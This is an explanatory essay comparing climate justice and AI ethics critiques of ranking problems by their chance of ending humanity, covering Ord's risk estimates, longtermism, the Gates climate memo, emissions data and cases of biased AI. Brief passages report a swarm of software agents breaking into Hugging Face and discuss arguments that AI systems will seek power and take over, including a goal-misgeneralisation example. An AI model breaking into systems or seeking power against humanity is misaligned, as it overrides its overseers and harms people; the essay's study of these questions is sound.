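# The climate justice and AI ethics critiques of existential-risk framing compared

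## The two disputes and the charge they share

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, in the wider definition, of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. A small academic field studies such risks, and two groups of critics object to the influence of its ideas on public priorities. Climate justice writers charge that ranking problems by their chance of ending humanity discounts the harm that warming already does to poor and colonised peoples. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) ethics charge that talk of extinction by AI draws attention from the discrimination, surveillance and exploitation that AI systems cause now. The critics come from different fields, but they make much the same complaint about some of the same people.

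### The four groups

McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, traces the existential-risk field to a few prominent institutions and to a form of utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the best act is the one that produces the most well-being. Early writers in the field stressed how much well-being a long and technologically advanced future could hold. The dominant position in the field today is longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. Existential-risk researchers also study global catastrophic risks, which are risks of death or collapse on a world scale that humanity would probably survive. They study these largely because such an event could help them understand extinction or could help cause it.

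The critics object to existential-risk framing, the practice of judging how much a problem matters mainly by its chance of causing an existential catastrophe. People can study extinction without judging problems this way. Fearing extinction does not require longtermism either, because anyone who expects a catastrophe within ten years has enough reason to fear it for the sake of people now alive.

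Climate justice is a field of study and a movement concerned with who caused climate change, who suffers from it and who owes what to whom. Academic philosophers in the field argue mostly about historical blame, global redistribution, and the duties of mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions to limit future warming, and adaptation means reducing the damage from warming that has happened or can no longer be avoided.

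These philosophers and the longtermists judge the same political record very differently. Henry Shue, who writes on climate justice, calls political action on climate "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". The longtermist philosopher William MacAskill writes that "we are making great progress on climate change". McLaughlin observes that MacAskill does not deny that the world will overshoot its targets by a wide margin, so he and Shue must be looking at the same facts. The two groups also differ over blame. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a longtermist book on existential risk, thinks it would be a disaster if protecting the future became the cause of one political side. Climate justice writers take sides openly because they see who did this to whom as the central question.

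The two AI groups are harder to tell apart by name. AI ethics is a research and advocacy camp concerned mainly with harms from existing AI systems, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. The AI safety camp is concerned mainly with catastrophic risks from more capable AI, including loss of human control. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, lists biased software, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's carbon footprint among the usual topics of AI ethics. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the camps as differing mostly in emphasis.

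Neither label fits well. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that longtermism is itself a position in ethics, and that biased policing software is a safety problem for the people it affects. The older labels, "near-term" and "long-term", are now even less accurate, because discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, while many people in AI safety now expect a catastrophe within a few years.

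Many people belong to more than one group. Häggström has tried for over a decade to work in both AI camps. McLaughlin, a climate justice philosopher, rejects the longtermist account of existential risk but still thinks theories of climate justice should consider making room for the concept. Climate justice writers and AI ethics researchers share an interest in AI's carbon footprint. Bristow and colleagues find that members of both AI camps support many of the same policy proposals, and add that many views on AI fit neither camp.

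### What each side alleges

In the climate dispute, MacAskill accepts that warming will do the most harm to the people who did least to cause it. But he and Ord class it as a danger that humanity would survive, so they rank it below dangers that humanity might not survive. Climate justice writers object that the survival of the species is the wrong test for an injustice that some people are doing to others. Many of them add that Indigenous peoples have already been through the cultural destruction, displacement and mass death that others fear for humanity as a whole. McLaughlin calls that grievance understandable and cites it as one reason for his reservations about the term "existential risk".

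AI ethics researchers direct their charge at a neighbouring camp, whose warnings of an AI takeover, they say, divert funders, scholars and regulators from people whom AI systems harm today, such as someone who loses a job or a loan to a biased automated decision. Some say that the warnings also help the companies responsible to recruit staff. Bristow and colleagues collected these complaints from the dispute and report them without endorsing them. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026), Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and four colleagues make a variant of the charge. They call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and see the bigger threat in reckless "hyperscaling" by companies racing to build human-level AI.

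In the climate dispute, warming as a whole ranks low against other threats, including AI, whereas the AI dispute is about which effects of a single technology should come first. Climate activists can therefore answer the low ranking by arguing that warming does threaten extinction, as many do, but nobody is likely to argue that biased hiring software does.

### The common form

Written out in full, the charge has five steps:

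1. Some people bear serious harm now, from warming or from AI systems. "Present harm" in what follows means harm that is already occurring and that someone can document.
2. Influential people adopt an existential-risk framing and rank problems by their chance of ending humanity.
3. In such a ranking present harm comes low, because it will not end humanity.
4. As a result, attention, money and law go to the prevention of extinction and away from present harm.
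5. The people who chose the ranking are not the people who bear the harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that the harm exists. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people to warn of extinction by AI, says that bias and discrimination are happening now and demand urgent attention. But he ranks them as a less serious threat than the possibility of machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence."

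People can reject the ranking on two separate grounds. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the root disagreement between the AI camps may be over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Most people in AI safety think it will come if development continues, while most in AI ethics think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values. AI safety work mostly has the utilitarian aim of protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, whereas AI ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Someone who shared all the values of the AI ethics camp but came to believe that an AI takeover was likely by 2030 could rank it first for the sake of those same people.

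The fourth step contains the distraction claim, which is that talk of extinction reduces the attention, money or law given to present harm. This is an empirical claim that the first three steps don't establish, so it needs its own evidence. A philosopher may rank warming tenth among the world's problems without changing any budget. Häggström notes that the effect could in principle be the opposite, if alarm about one danger of AI makes people care more about AI's effects in general.

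The two fields seem to differ considerably in who chose the ranking. The complaint against AI safety researchers is that they are a narrow group, mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent backgrounds. In climate politics, some of the strongest talk of extinction comes from the people being harmed. Nemonte Nenquimo, who co-founded an Indigenous-led organisation that campaigns against rainforest destruction in Ecuador, accused western civilisation in an open letter of "killing life on Earth". McLaughlin finds such language everywhere in climate activism and almost nowhere in the philosophy of climate justice. The two disputes may therefore be parallel at one step but not at another. Even where the fifth step is true, it doesn't show that a ranking is mistaken, but it does give a reason to check the ranking with more suspicion.

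Critics in both fields often add a shared-cause claim, that present harm and future catastrophe have the same source, so one measure can reduce both. The charge does not depend on this claim, because a person could accept all five steps of the charge and still think that biased software and runaway AI have unrelated causes.

### The disputes since 2016

By 2016, people worried about AI had a standard text in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and governments had just agreed in Paris to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. Over the following years, the argument over climate and extinction grew mainly through protest and books. McLaughlin writes that climate justice philosophers have been silent on existential risk, naming a 2017 work by Catriona McKinnon as an exception, and cites Kyle Whyte (2018) for the point that Indigenous peoples have already lived through such losses.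 In 2019, the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg told a London protest by the group Extinction Rebellion that "we are now facing an existential crisis". Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the group, argued in a book that year that human survival depended largely on revolutionary change within a decade.

The longtermist books came next. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave his odds for each threat to humanity, and MacAskill's 2022 book described rich countries as able to adapt even to extreme warming. That year, the writer Émile Torres gathered statements from climate and environmental scientists who thought MacAskill's claims were seriously misguided. Also in 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues pointed out how little research existed on the effects of very high warming.

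On the AI side, scholars were already writing about a near-term and a long-term camp by 2019, and some stressed how much the two had in common. Outsiders could still miss the division. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 talk that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms. He said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

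Two public statements in the spring of 2023 made the quarrel famous. In March the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, along with sharp criticism from researchers who said that it dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harm the industry was already doing. Then hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of leading American laboratories, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction by AI to be treated as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, as Digital Journal's *Doomsday tech* (2026) recalls. A *Nature* editorial that year told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Häggström looked for similar demands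 from the safety side and found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are among the most pessimistic people in AI safety, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same year Bill Gates, who has long funded climate work, published an essay arguing that climate change would not end humanity. In August 2026 he published another on the risks of AI.

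A few weeks later, the two subjects were in the news together. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New details of the attack had just come out when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance above 10% within ten years. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that both men said current models pose no threat of extinction. They feared systems that nobody has built yet, so an AI ethics researcher had the same objection as in 2023.

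Four days after Coxon's post, his former chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed immediately, according to Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026). In his last column, which Infobae carried in Spanish, a New York Times technology columnist credited Coxon with doing what years of opinion essays and AI summits had failed to do. He also reported opposition from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wanted the industry to speed up, and from President Trump, who called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

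The critics answered within days. Lennard (2026) repeated the old charge in her headline, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and named data centres and AI weapons among the harms readers risked overlooking. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* pointed to the Israeli army's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza, a case of AI working as its users intended. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists treated industry insiders as the only experts. He quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and objected to building regulation "around a future fantasy".

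Writers on climate responded in different ways. On 9 September the environmental journalist Andy Revkin reproduced Coxon's message, and his *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026) urged readers mainly concerned about climate change to take up AI as well. Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* listed AI beside asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman treated the politics of AI and of climate as one story. In India, Bhattacharya and Bera's *Our house is on fire* granted that the odds quoted for an AI catastrophe deserved to be taken seriously, even if the arithmetic was unscientific, but argued for fearing climate change more.

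Later in the month, Chico Harlan of the New York Times devoted an article to the comparison, and The Star reprinted it as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). Harlan noted that both dangers come from human activity, that giant companies have enormous influence over both, and that some climate campaigners feared losing political attention to AI. Trump had also connected the two dangers, in order to dismiss them both. He wrote on social media that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had recently said climate change would destroy the world.

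## Ranking problems by their chance of ending humanity

Trump's claim does not fit the people who have warned longest about AI, because several of them have said that climate change will probably not destroy the world. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has put large sums into research on existential risk, told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change would be an existential risk only in a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself, as probably happened on Venus. He thought superintelligent AI could pose an existential risk within 10 or 50 years, and that getting AI right would make the other risks easier to manage. In 2014, the investor Peter Thiel complained that people spent "way too much time thinking about climate change" and "way too little thinking about AI". Torres collected these remarks in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs,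 2021).

Both opinions follow from the same rule of existential-risk framing. It ranks a danger that might leave no survivors above one that would leave some to rebuild, even if the first has not yet hurt anyone.

### Ord's odds

Ord gave the ranking its best-known numbers in *The Precipice*. His best guesses for an existential catastrophe within a hundred years were 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. By these estimates, AI is a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe. The estimates use the wider definition of existential risk, which covers more than extinction.

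Ord looked for a way that climate change could end humanity, but found one "difficult to see" even at 13°C of warming, because people could still grow crops in some regions and survive in some places without air conditioning. MacAskill wrote that temperate regions would come through seven to ten degrees of warming "relatively unscathed". John Halstead, who has also written about climate from a longtermist perspective, called climate change "a great illustration of how society can make progress on a problem". McLaughlin, who quotes all three, attributes some of this confidence to a belief that warming will stay below the old worst-case projections.

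Ord revisited his odds in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. But he judged that climate risk had fallen. On AI, he saw the risk lowered by governments beginning to take the danger seriously and raised by the largest technology companies starting to race each other.

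Ord's reasons for the climate verdict show that the rule gives most weight to extreme outcomes. Emissions were no longer heading for the worst of the four standard pathways that climate scientists had used, on which many of the direst predictions depend. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, had also narrowed its likely range for how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Much of Ord's existential risk had come from the chance, about 1 in 6, that the true figure was above 4.5°C, so a lower top to the range reduced his estimate of the risk. The bottom of the range rose by a full degree, which made mild warming less likely. Ord called the change "a mixed blessing", but losing the mild outcomes has little effect on a measure of existential risk.

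A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Precipice Revisited* objected that Ord had left out how much damage each degree of warming does. Between its 2014 and 2022 reports, the IPCC had lowered the temperatures at which it expected several kinds of serious damage, in some cases by about a degree. The reader still expected the better news on warming to outweigh this. Someone who appears to be Ord replied, agreeing that this was "a serious negative update" and acknowledging that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate too.

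### What the critics object to

Torres starts from the arithmetic longtermists use to defend the rule. Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill calculate that if a hundred trillion people are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. A millionth of a percentage point is 1 in 100 million, and a hundred trillion divided by 100 million is a million. Torres imagines the two philosophers choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that makes those future lives very slightly more likely. Because their calculation values the two options equally, they would have to flip a coin to decide.

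Torres then applies this to warming. Bostrom had called even a breakdown of global civilisation "a potentially recoverable setback". In response, Torres points to the people of the Maldives, who will lose their homeland, and the 18 million people in Bangladesh who may have to move by 2050. Torres concludes that, on longtermist reasoning, the deaths of billions need not trouble anyone much so long as enough of civilisation survived.

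That conclusion fits strong longtermism better than the weaker kind. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that one can often ignore the first hundred or even thousand years of an action's effects, and treat them as "little more than tie-breakers". But MacAskill's popular book presents the far future as one priority among several. Someone who holds that view can spend money to prevent a billion deaths without contradicting it.

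In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary thinks the difference between weak and strong longtermism doesn't matter. She objects to Ord and MacAskill's question of whether warming will drive humanity extinct or "only" kill billions. Putting that question first, she argues, makes the people whom climate change is already killing and uprooting look relatively unimportant. Most of them belong to racialised and Indigenous groups, and they are vulnerable because of long histories of injustice.

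Crary also rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's suggestion to give extinction less weight and return to relieving poverty. Singer's work inspired effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible per unit of money, from which longtermism grew. Crary replies that adding up well-being from a detached standpoint will miss injustice whether or not the sum includes future people. Understanding why a group is poor or exposed to floods requires knowing who did what to it, and a total of well-being doesn't include that information.

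Torres and Crary both cite Nick Beckstead, a longtermist who applied the rule to people instead of problems. He argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country could be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries innovate more and so do more to shape the far future. He later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first, but as Crary observes, he did not withdraw the reasoning.

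Karpf's *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* (2022) made the complaint about both climate and AI. He takes his title from novels by William Gibson, in which a slow combination of droughts, crop failures and failing antibiotics kills 80% of humanity. Karpf doubts that a longtermist could count this as a very great loss, because the population could recover within a century or two and the technology would still be there. He thinks a focus on existential risk gives people an excuse to ignore inequality, racism and warming that will "wipe out island nations" but not end humanity. He says the same of AI, contrasting debates about perfect machine intelligence with research on software that learns from records of racist policing. He still agrees that people should guard against existential risks, and proposes only that they give less weight to lives further in the future.

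### What longtermists can answer

McLaughlin finds that the longtermists in this dispute agree that countries should cut emissions and that doing so would bring large benefits. MacAskill describes possible damage to poor farming countries in the tropics as a "colossal injustice", though Crary complains that he treats it as something that may happen later and sets aside how to respond to it. A government could also rank AI first and still spend far more on climate, because power grids cost more than computer science research.

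Longtermists also say warming can raise other risks. According to Crary, Ord argues that environmental damage is less likely to cause extinction directly than to cause political instability that worsens other dangers. Crary asks why that should make the damage any less urgent. McLaughlin thinks the indirect routes are much more likely, such as war between states, the spread of disease and the simultaneous collapse of several social systems. These could begin at lower temperatures than Ord and MacAskill consider.

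A list that rates each danger separately can understate the risk from climate change if indirect effects count. Suppose, for illustration, that warming raises Ord's odds for nuclear war and for pandemics by a tenth. That adds about 1 in 290, which is more than three times his figure for climate change itself but still far below his 1 in 10 for AI. Indirect effects are a good reason for a longtermist to take warming more seriously, but they would have to be very large to put it above AI.

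### A worked example

An example shows how much of the ranking depends on those trillions of future people. A donor can fund one of three projects, each at the same cost. The first cuts the risk of extinction from climate change by 1% of its present size, and the second does the same for extinction from AI. The third prevents 1% of the deaths that warming causes over the next 20 years. The example uses Ord's odds and counts every existential catastrophe as the death of all 8 billion people alive. It assumes that warming kills 250,000 people a year, or 5 million in 20 years.

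| Project | Size of the problem | Expected lives saved, counting living people only | Expected lives saved, with 10¹⁶ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 80,000 | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction by AI | 1 in 10 | 8 million | 10¹³ |
| Deaths from warming | 5 million deaths | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The figure of 10¹⁶ future people lies between two that Greaves and MacAskill use, 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸. Counting those people makes the gap between preventing extinction and preventing deaths from warming enormous, which Torres finds appalling. But even a donor who cared only about people alive today would choose the AI project, because at odds of 1 in 10 it saves 160 times as many of them as the project against climate deaths.

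If only living people count, the AI project would rank equal with the project against climate extinction if the odds of extinction by AI fell to 1 in 1,000, and with the project to prevent 50,000 deaths from warming if they fell to 1 in 1,600. At 1 in 10,000, a donor would expect the AI project to save 8,000 living people, fewer than either climate project. If the donor also counts 10¹⁶ future people, the AI project still ranks below the one against climate extinction, but it ranks above the one against deaths from warming unless the odds are below 1 in 2 billion. Counting future people therefore changes the choice between preventing extinction by AI and helping the victims of warming only if the odds of extinction by AI are between 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 2 billion. At 1 in 10, counting them doesn't change the ranking, which is why the dispute over AI depends largely on probability.

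The order of the two climate projects is much less certain. Ord's odds cover a century, but the example counts only 20 years of deaths. At the same rate, 25 million people would die over a century. Preventing 1% of those deaths would save 250,000 people, three times as many as the project against climate extinction. AI would still come first as long as its odds were above 1 in 320.

The weakest assumption is that the same money buys a 1% cut in every case. Doctors know how to prevent deaths from heat and diarrhoea, but nobody has measured what reduces the risk from AI, and a donor could accept Ord's 1 in 10 estimate while doubting that any grant would change it. The example also omits the present harms that AI ethics researchers study, such as wrongly refused loans and false arrests, because it counts only lives saved and these harms, though serious, seldom kill anyone.

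Some critics of the AI ranking dispute the probability directly. *Critical review of The Precipice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges Ord's odds for AI and engineered pandemics. It rejects the reply that lower odds would still be too high, because Ord's main thesis is that the present risk is uniquely high and cannot last.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a leading argument for expecting an AI takeover. It starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad, a philosopher, points out that this doesn't show they would take over. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecast of catastrophe needs evidence that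 AI systems will probably want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Thorstad finds that neither the usual informal case nor an influential set of mathematical theorems establishes this.

Defenders of the informal case cite systems that learned the wrong goal in training, such as one that collected keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad answers that these systems were very simple, and any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. But a system can understand an instruction without caring about it. Ord made that point in his 2024 talk, saying the difficulty was no longer giving AI enough information about ethics but "making them care". Thorstad's criticism should lower the estimate of anyone who relied on the power-seeking argument, but it doesn't show that the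 odds are below 1 in 1,600, because the conclusion of a failed argument can still be true.

### Misclassified, or the wrong test

Critics of climate change's low rank can argue either that warming could end humanity and Ord misclassified it, or that ending humanity is the wrong test. People often conflate these objections, and Torres has made both. In the 2021 essay, Torres concedes that a runaway scenario is unlikely and criticizes the test. In the 2022 essay, Torres disputes the classification, citing scientists who reject what MacAskill wrote about warming of seven to ten degrees.

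Both objections could be right, but they commit the critic to different claims. Someone who answers Ord with "climate is existential too" accepts that problems should be ranked by their chance of ending humanity and disputes only where warming ranks. Their case for prioritizing climate then depends on the unsettled science of extreme warming. If researchers established that humanity would survive it, that case would fail, even though the danger to people in Bangladesh would be unchanged.

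Winning that argument might not help the critic much either. If the critic persuaded everyone that the odds of extinction by climate change are 1 in 100, ten times Ord's figure, the project against climate extinction in the worked example would save 800,000 living people, still a tenth of the AI figure. The project against deaths from warming would still save 50,000. A donor who followed these numbers would fund research into worst cases before flood shelters.

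McLaughlin notes that writers also use "existential" for a threat to the existence of a single community or state. An islander who calls warming existential because the sea threatens her country's existence isn't making a claim about the species, so she doesn't accept Ord's test.

Most AI ethics researchers cannot use the classification argument. They can deny that an AI takeover is likely, or they can reject the test. Karpf did both when he argued that human-level AI may never exist and that existential risk should not crowd out every other kind. The denial became harder to defend as AI systems improved, whereas the objection to the test applies however likely a takeover is. But a critic who relies on that objection alone has to explain why a documented injustice should come before a 1 in 10 chance that everyone dies, including the victims of the injustice.

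### The Gates memo

In October 2025 Bill Gates started from much the same view of warming as Tallinn but drew a quite different conclusion. In *Three tough truths about climate*, Gates (2025) told the delegates to COP30, the UN climate summit in Brazil the following month, that a "doomsday view" of warming was wrong. He agreed with Ord that climate change would hurt poor people most but "will not lead to humanity's demise". But he asked for more spending on vaccines, malaria prevention and better seeds, with human welfare as the measure of success. He also wanted disease and extreme weather to get attention "in proportion to the suffering they cause".

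Gates supported this with death counts. Extreme heat kills about 500,000 people a year (including some who would have died without warming), while poverty-related health problems kill about 8 million. He cited a projection of deaths from climate change by the University of Chicago's Climate Impact Lab, which fell by more than half once the researchers accounted for economic growth in poor countries. Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for those countries, had prevented 19 million deaths for $22 billion, or a little over $1,000 each. Castanet's *Bill Gates calls for climate fight to shift focus from curbing emissions* quotes him telling reporters that he would "let the temperature go up 0.1 degree to get rid of malaria".

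The judgement that warming is survivable therefore doesn't by itself make the poor a lower priority. Ord's ranking also requires the premise that problems which could end humanity come first. Gates left out that premise and put present suffering first. He also made his own distraction claim, against climate campaigners he cast as doomsayers. He wrote that their outlook was "diverting resources" from the best ways to improve life in a warming world.

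Many climate advocates were still angry. Campaign for Nature, a conservation group, replied in *Bill Gates’ Harmful Climate Strategy Pivot* that a retreat from cutting emissions would abandon people in Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Mekong Delta and Arctic Alaska, who are losing their homelands now. It also objected that Gates treated the money as a fixed pool, without calling on the United States to restore its development aid or on anyone to tax fossil fuel profits. The economist Jeffrey Sachs saw "no reason to pit poverty reduction versus climate transformation". The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather was milder in Skeptical Science's *On the Gates climate memo*. He granted some trade-offs but saw them more as policy priorities, and thought Gates "a bit too cavalier" about the risks of warming.

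The main disagreement is over whether the pool of money is fixed. Gates had reason to assume it was, since rich countries were cutting aid and Gavi expected 25% less money over the next five years than over the previous five. An official dividing next year's aid budget has to choose between vaccines and sea walls, but a campaigner can dispute the size of the budget, and climate justice writers think those who caused the warming should pay for the sea walls anyway. Gates wrote about helping the poor efficiently and said little about what large emitters owe them. His approach is close to the repair that Singer had proposed and Crary had rejected.

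Other replies focused on the word "demise". DeSmog's *Lessons for Climate Advocates From the Bill Gates ‘Climate Hack’* mainly disputed the classification, blaming advocates for being too shy about famine and a "hothouse earth" that would make life as we know it impossible. Daniel Swain, a climate scientist at the University of California, came closer to rejecting the test. In e-mc2.gr's *Scientists criticize ‘straw man’ arguments in Bill Gates climate memo*, he says Gates set up a "false binary" between a world where everything is fine and the end of the world, when a great many bad things can happen in between. The geographer Mike Hulme agreed with Gates on the classification. Hulme (2025), in *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, calls climate change a real risk but "not existential", and would put it within a wider set of goals for human and ecological welfare.

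Trump responded to Gates's memo by announcing that he had won "the War on the Climate Change Hoax" and that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong. Climate-Colored Goggles' *Climate scientists explain what Bill Gates got wrong* reports Trump's claim, then points out that Gates had called warming a problem that "needs to be solved". In his annual letter about two months later, Gates warned that unchecked climate change would join poverty and infectious disease as a main cause of enormous suffering, above all for the world's poorest people.

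## Who is harmed now and who defines catastrophe

Gates expects warming to increase the suffering of the poorest people, who emitted very little of the carbon dioxide that causes it. Climate justice writers base their case on that mismatch. AI ethics researchers similarly argue that companies and agencies gain from AI systems while other people suffer from the systems' errors. Both groups also ask why a few influential people should decide which harms count as catastrophes.

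### Who emits and who dies

The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* for its 2023 synthesis report estimates that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people live in conditions that make them highly vulnerable to climate change. Between 2010 and 2020, the death rate from floods, droughts and storms was 15 times higher in highly vulnerable regions than in regions with very low vulnerability.

According to the IPCC's 2022 *Summary for Policymakers* on mitigation, the least developed countries, a United Nations category for the poorest states, produced less than 0.4% of the carbon dioxide released by fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and small island developing states produced 0.5%. The Guardian's *Historical cumulative fossil CO2 emissions since 1850* (2026) puts the United States first, at 435 billion tonnes, more than China and Russia combined.

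| Place | Fossil CO2 since 1850, billion tonnes | Tonnes per person now living |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 435 | about 1,300 |
| China | 285 | about 200 |
| Germany | 95 | about 1,100 |
| United Kingdom | 76 | about 1,100 |
| India | 66 | about 45 |
| Least developed countries (to 2019) | under 7 | under 7 |

The ranking of countries depends on how emissions are counted. China comes second in total but far behind Germany per person. Counting only from 1990 would reduce the share of the countries that industrialized early, some of which argue that they can't be blamed for emissions they made in ignorance. But the United Nations published its first scientific assessment of warming in 1990, and about 42% of all net carbon dioxide emissions since 1850 came after 1989. Including emissions from clearing forests shifts some responsibility to other regions, though estimates of those emissions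 are uncertain by about 70%.

National totals also hide differences between households. The 10% of the world's households with the highest emissions per person produce 34–45% of household emissions, while the bottom half produce 13–15%. A household in the top tenth therefore emits, on average, 11 to 17 times as much as one in the bottom half. Even so, the least developed countries had about 13% of the world's people in 2019 but produced only 3.3% of its greenhouse gas emissions, excluding land use.

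The 15-fold gap in deaths is harder to interpret, because storms killed people before the planet warmed and much of the gap comes from weak housing, late warnings and poor health care. Gates would take that as a reason to make poor countries richer, but climate justice writers would also ask how those countries came to be poor.

### Two cases of harm by AI

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that the model gave higher risk scores to applicants without Dutch nationality, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring files got no explanation of the scores. Between 2005 and 2019, the authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of fraud. It often demanded that they repay the full benefit, which for many families came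 to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised each victim at least €30,000. The Dutch privacy regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data.

The model was only part of the cause. False accusations began years before it existed, and Dutch courts long allowed the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. One could reasonably call this a welfare policy scandal in which software played a part. AI ethics researchers would mostly agree, because they object to what institutions do with such software.

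In the more recent case, British police use facial recognition software to compare a suspect's picture with millions of custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office released tests of the software by the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. The tests measured how often it returned a match for someone who was not in the database. At one of the lower settings, these false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%.

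Liberty Investigates, a newsroom, reported from internal documents that police chiefs had known of the bias since September 2024. They had responded by requiring a closer resemblance before the software reported a match, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. A month later they reversed the decision because forces complained of losing leads. After the tests came out, the Home Office said it had bought a replacement without significant bias. An officer is supposed to check every match, so the error rates don't show how many people the police wrongly questioned or arrested.

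Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found the same pattern years earlier in *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies soon released versions with far fewer errors, so the fault was partly fixable once someone had measured it and named the companies. The British police chiefs also had measurements, but they went back to the less accurate setting because it gave them more leads.

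### Whyte on catastrophes that have already happened

Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar and activist, observes in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through the things non-Indigenous people dread most about climate change, including collapsing ecosystems, economic crashes and forced relocation. In the 19th century, the Potawatomi had to move from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, which had a different climate and lacked many of the plants and animals they knew. Whyte quotes Robin Kimmerer, who says of today's warming: "Once again, we are in a situation of forced climate change adaptation."

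Whyte also questions what counts as an extinction. Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, told him that when colonial rule cuts a people off from an important plant or animal, the loss is comparable to the species dying out. A global count of species would show no change. Whyte concludes that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia, so they don't picture climate change as a fall from stability into crisis.

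None of these events was an existential catastrophe by Ord's test. Whyte's argument shows that a definition based on the species leaves out losses that were total for the people who suffered them. It doesn't show that the test is incoherent, or that the death of everyone would be no worse than the destruction of one people. The peoples who suffered these losses also learned how a society holds together after a collapse, and a researcher who believes collapse has never happened will not think to ask them.

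Whyte (2020) argues in *Against Crisis Epistemology* that people who carry out colonial policies have often excused them as responses to a crisis. He examines two assumptions that make this excuse possible. One is that the crisis is unprecedented, so people can learn little from the past. The other is that it is urgent, so any harm done in responding to it is unfortunate but acceptable.

Whyte's example of the first is the resettlement of Indigenous communities from eroding coasts in the United States. Reporters and officials describe this as a new problem, although the country has been moving Indigenous peoples off their land since at least the 19th century. His example of urgency is the dam that flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery in Oregon, in the 1950s. Americans at the time used the Cold War to justify such dams, and a senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great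 donation".

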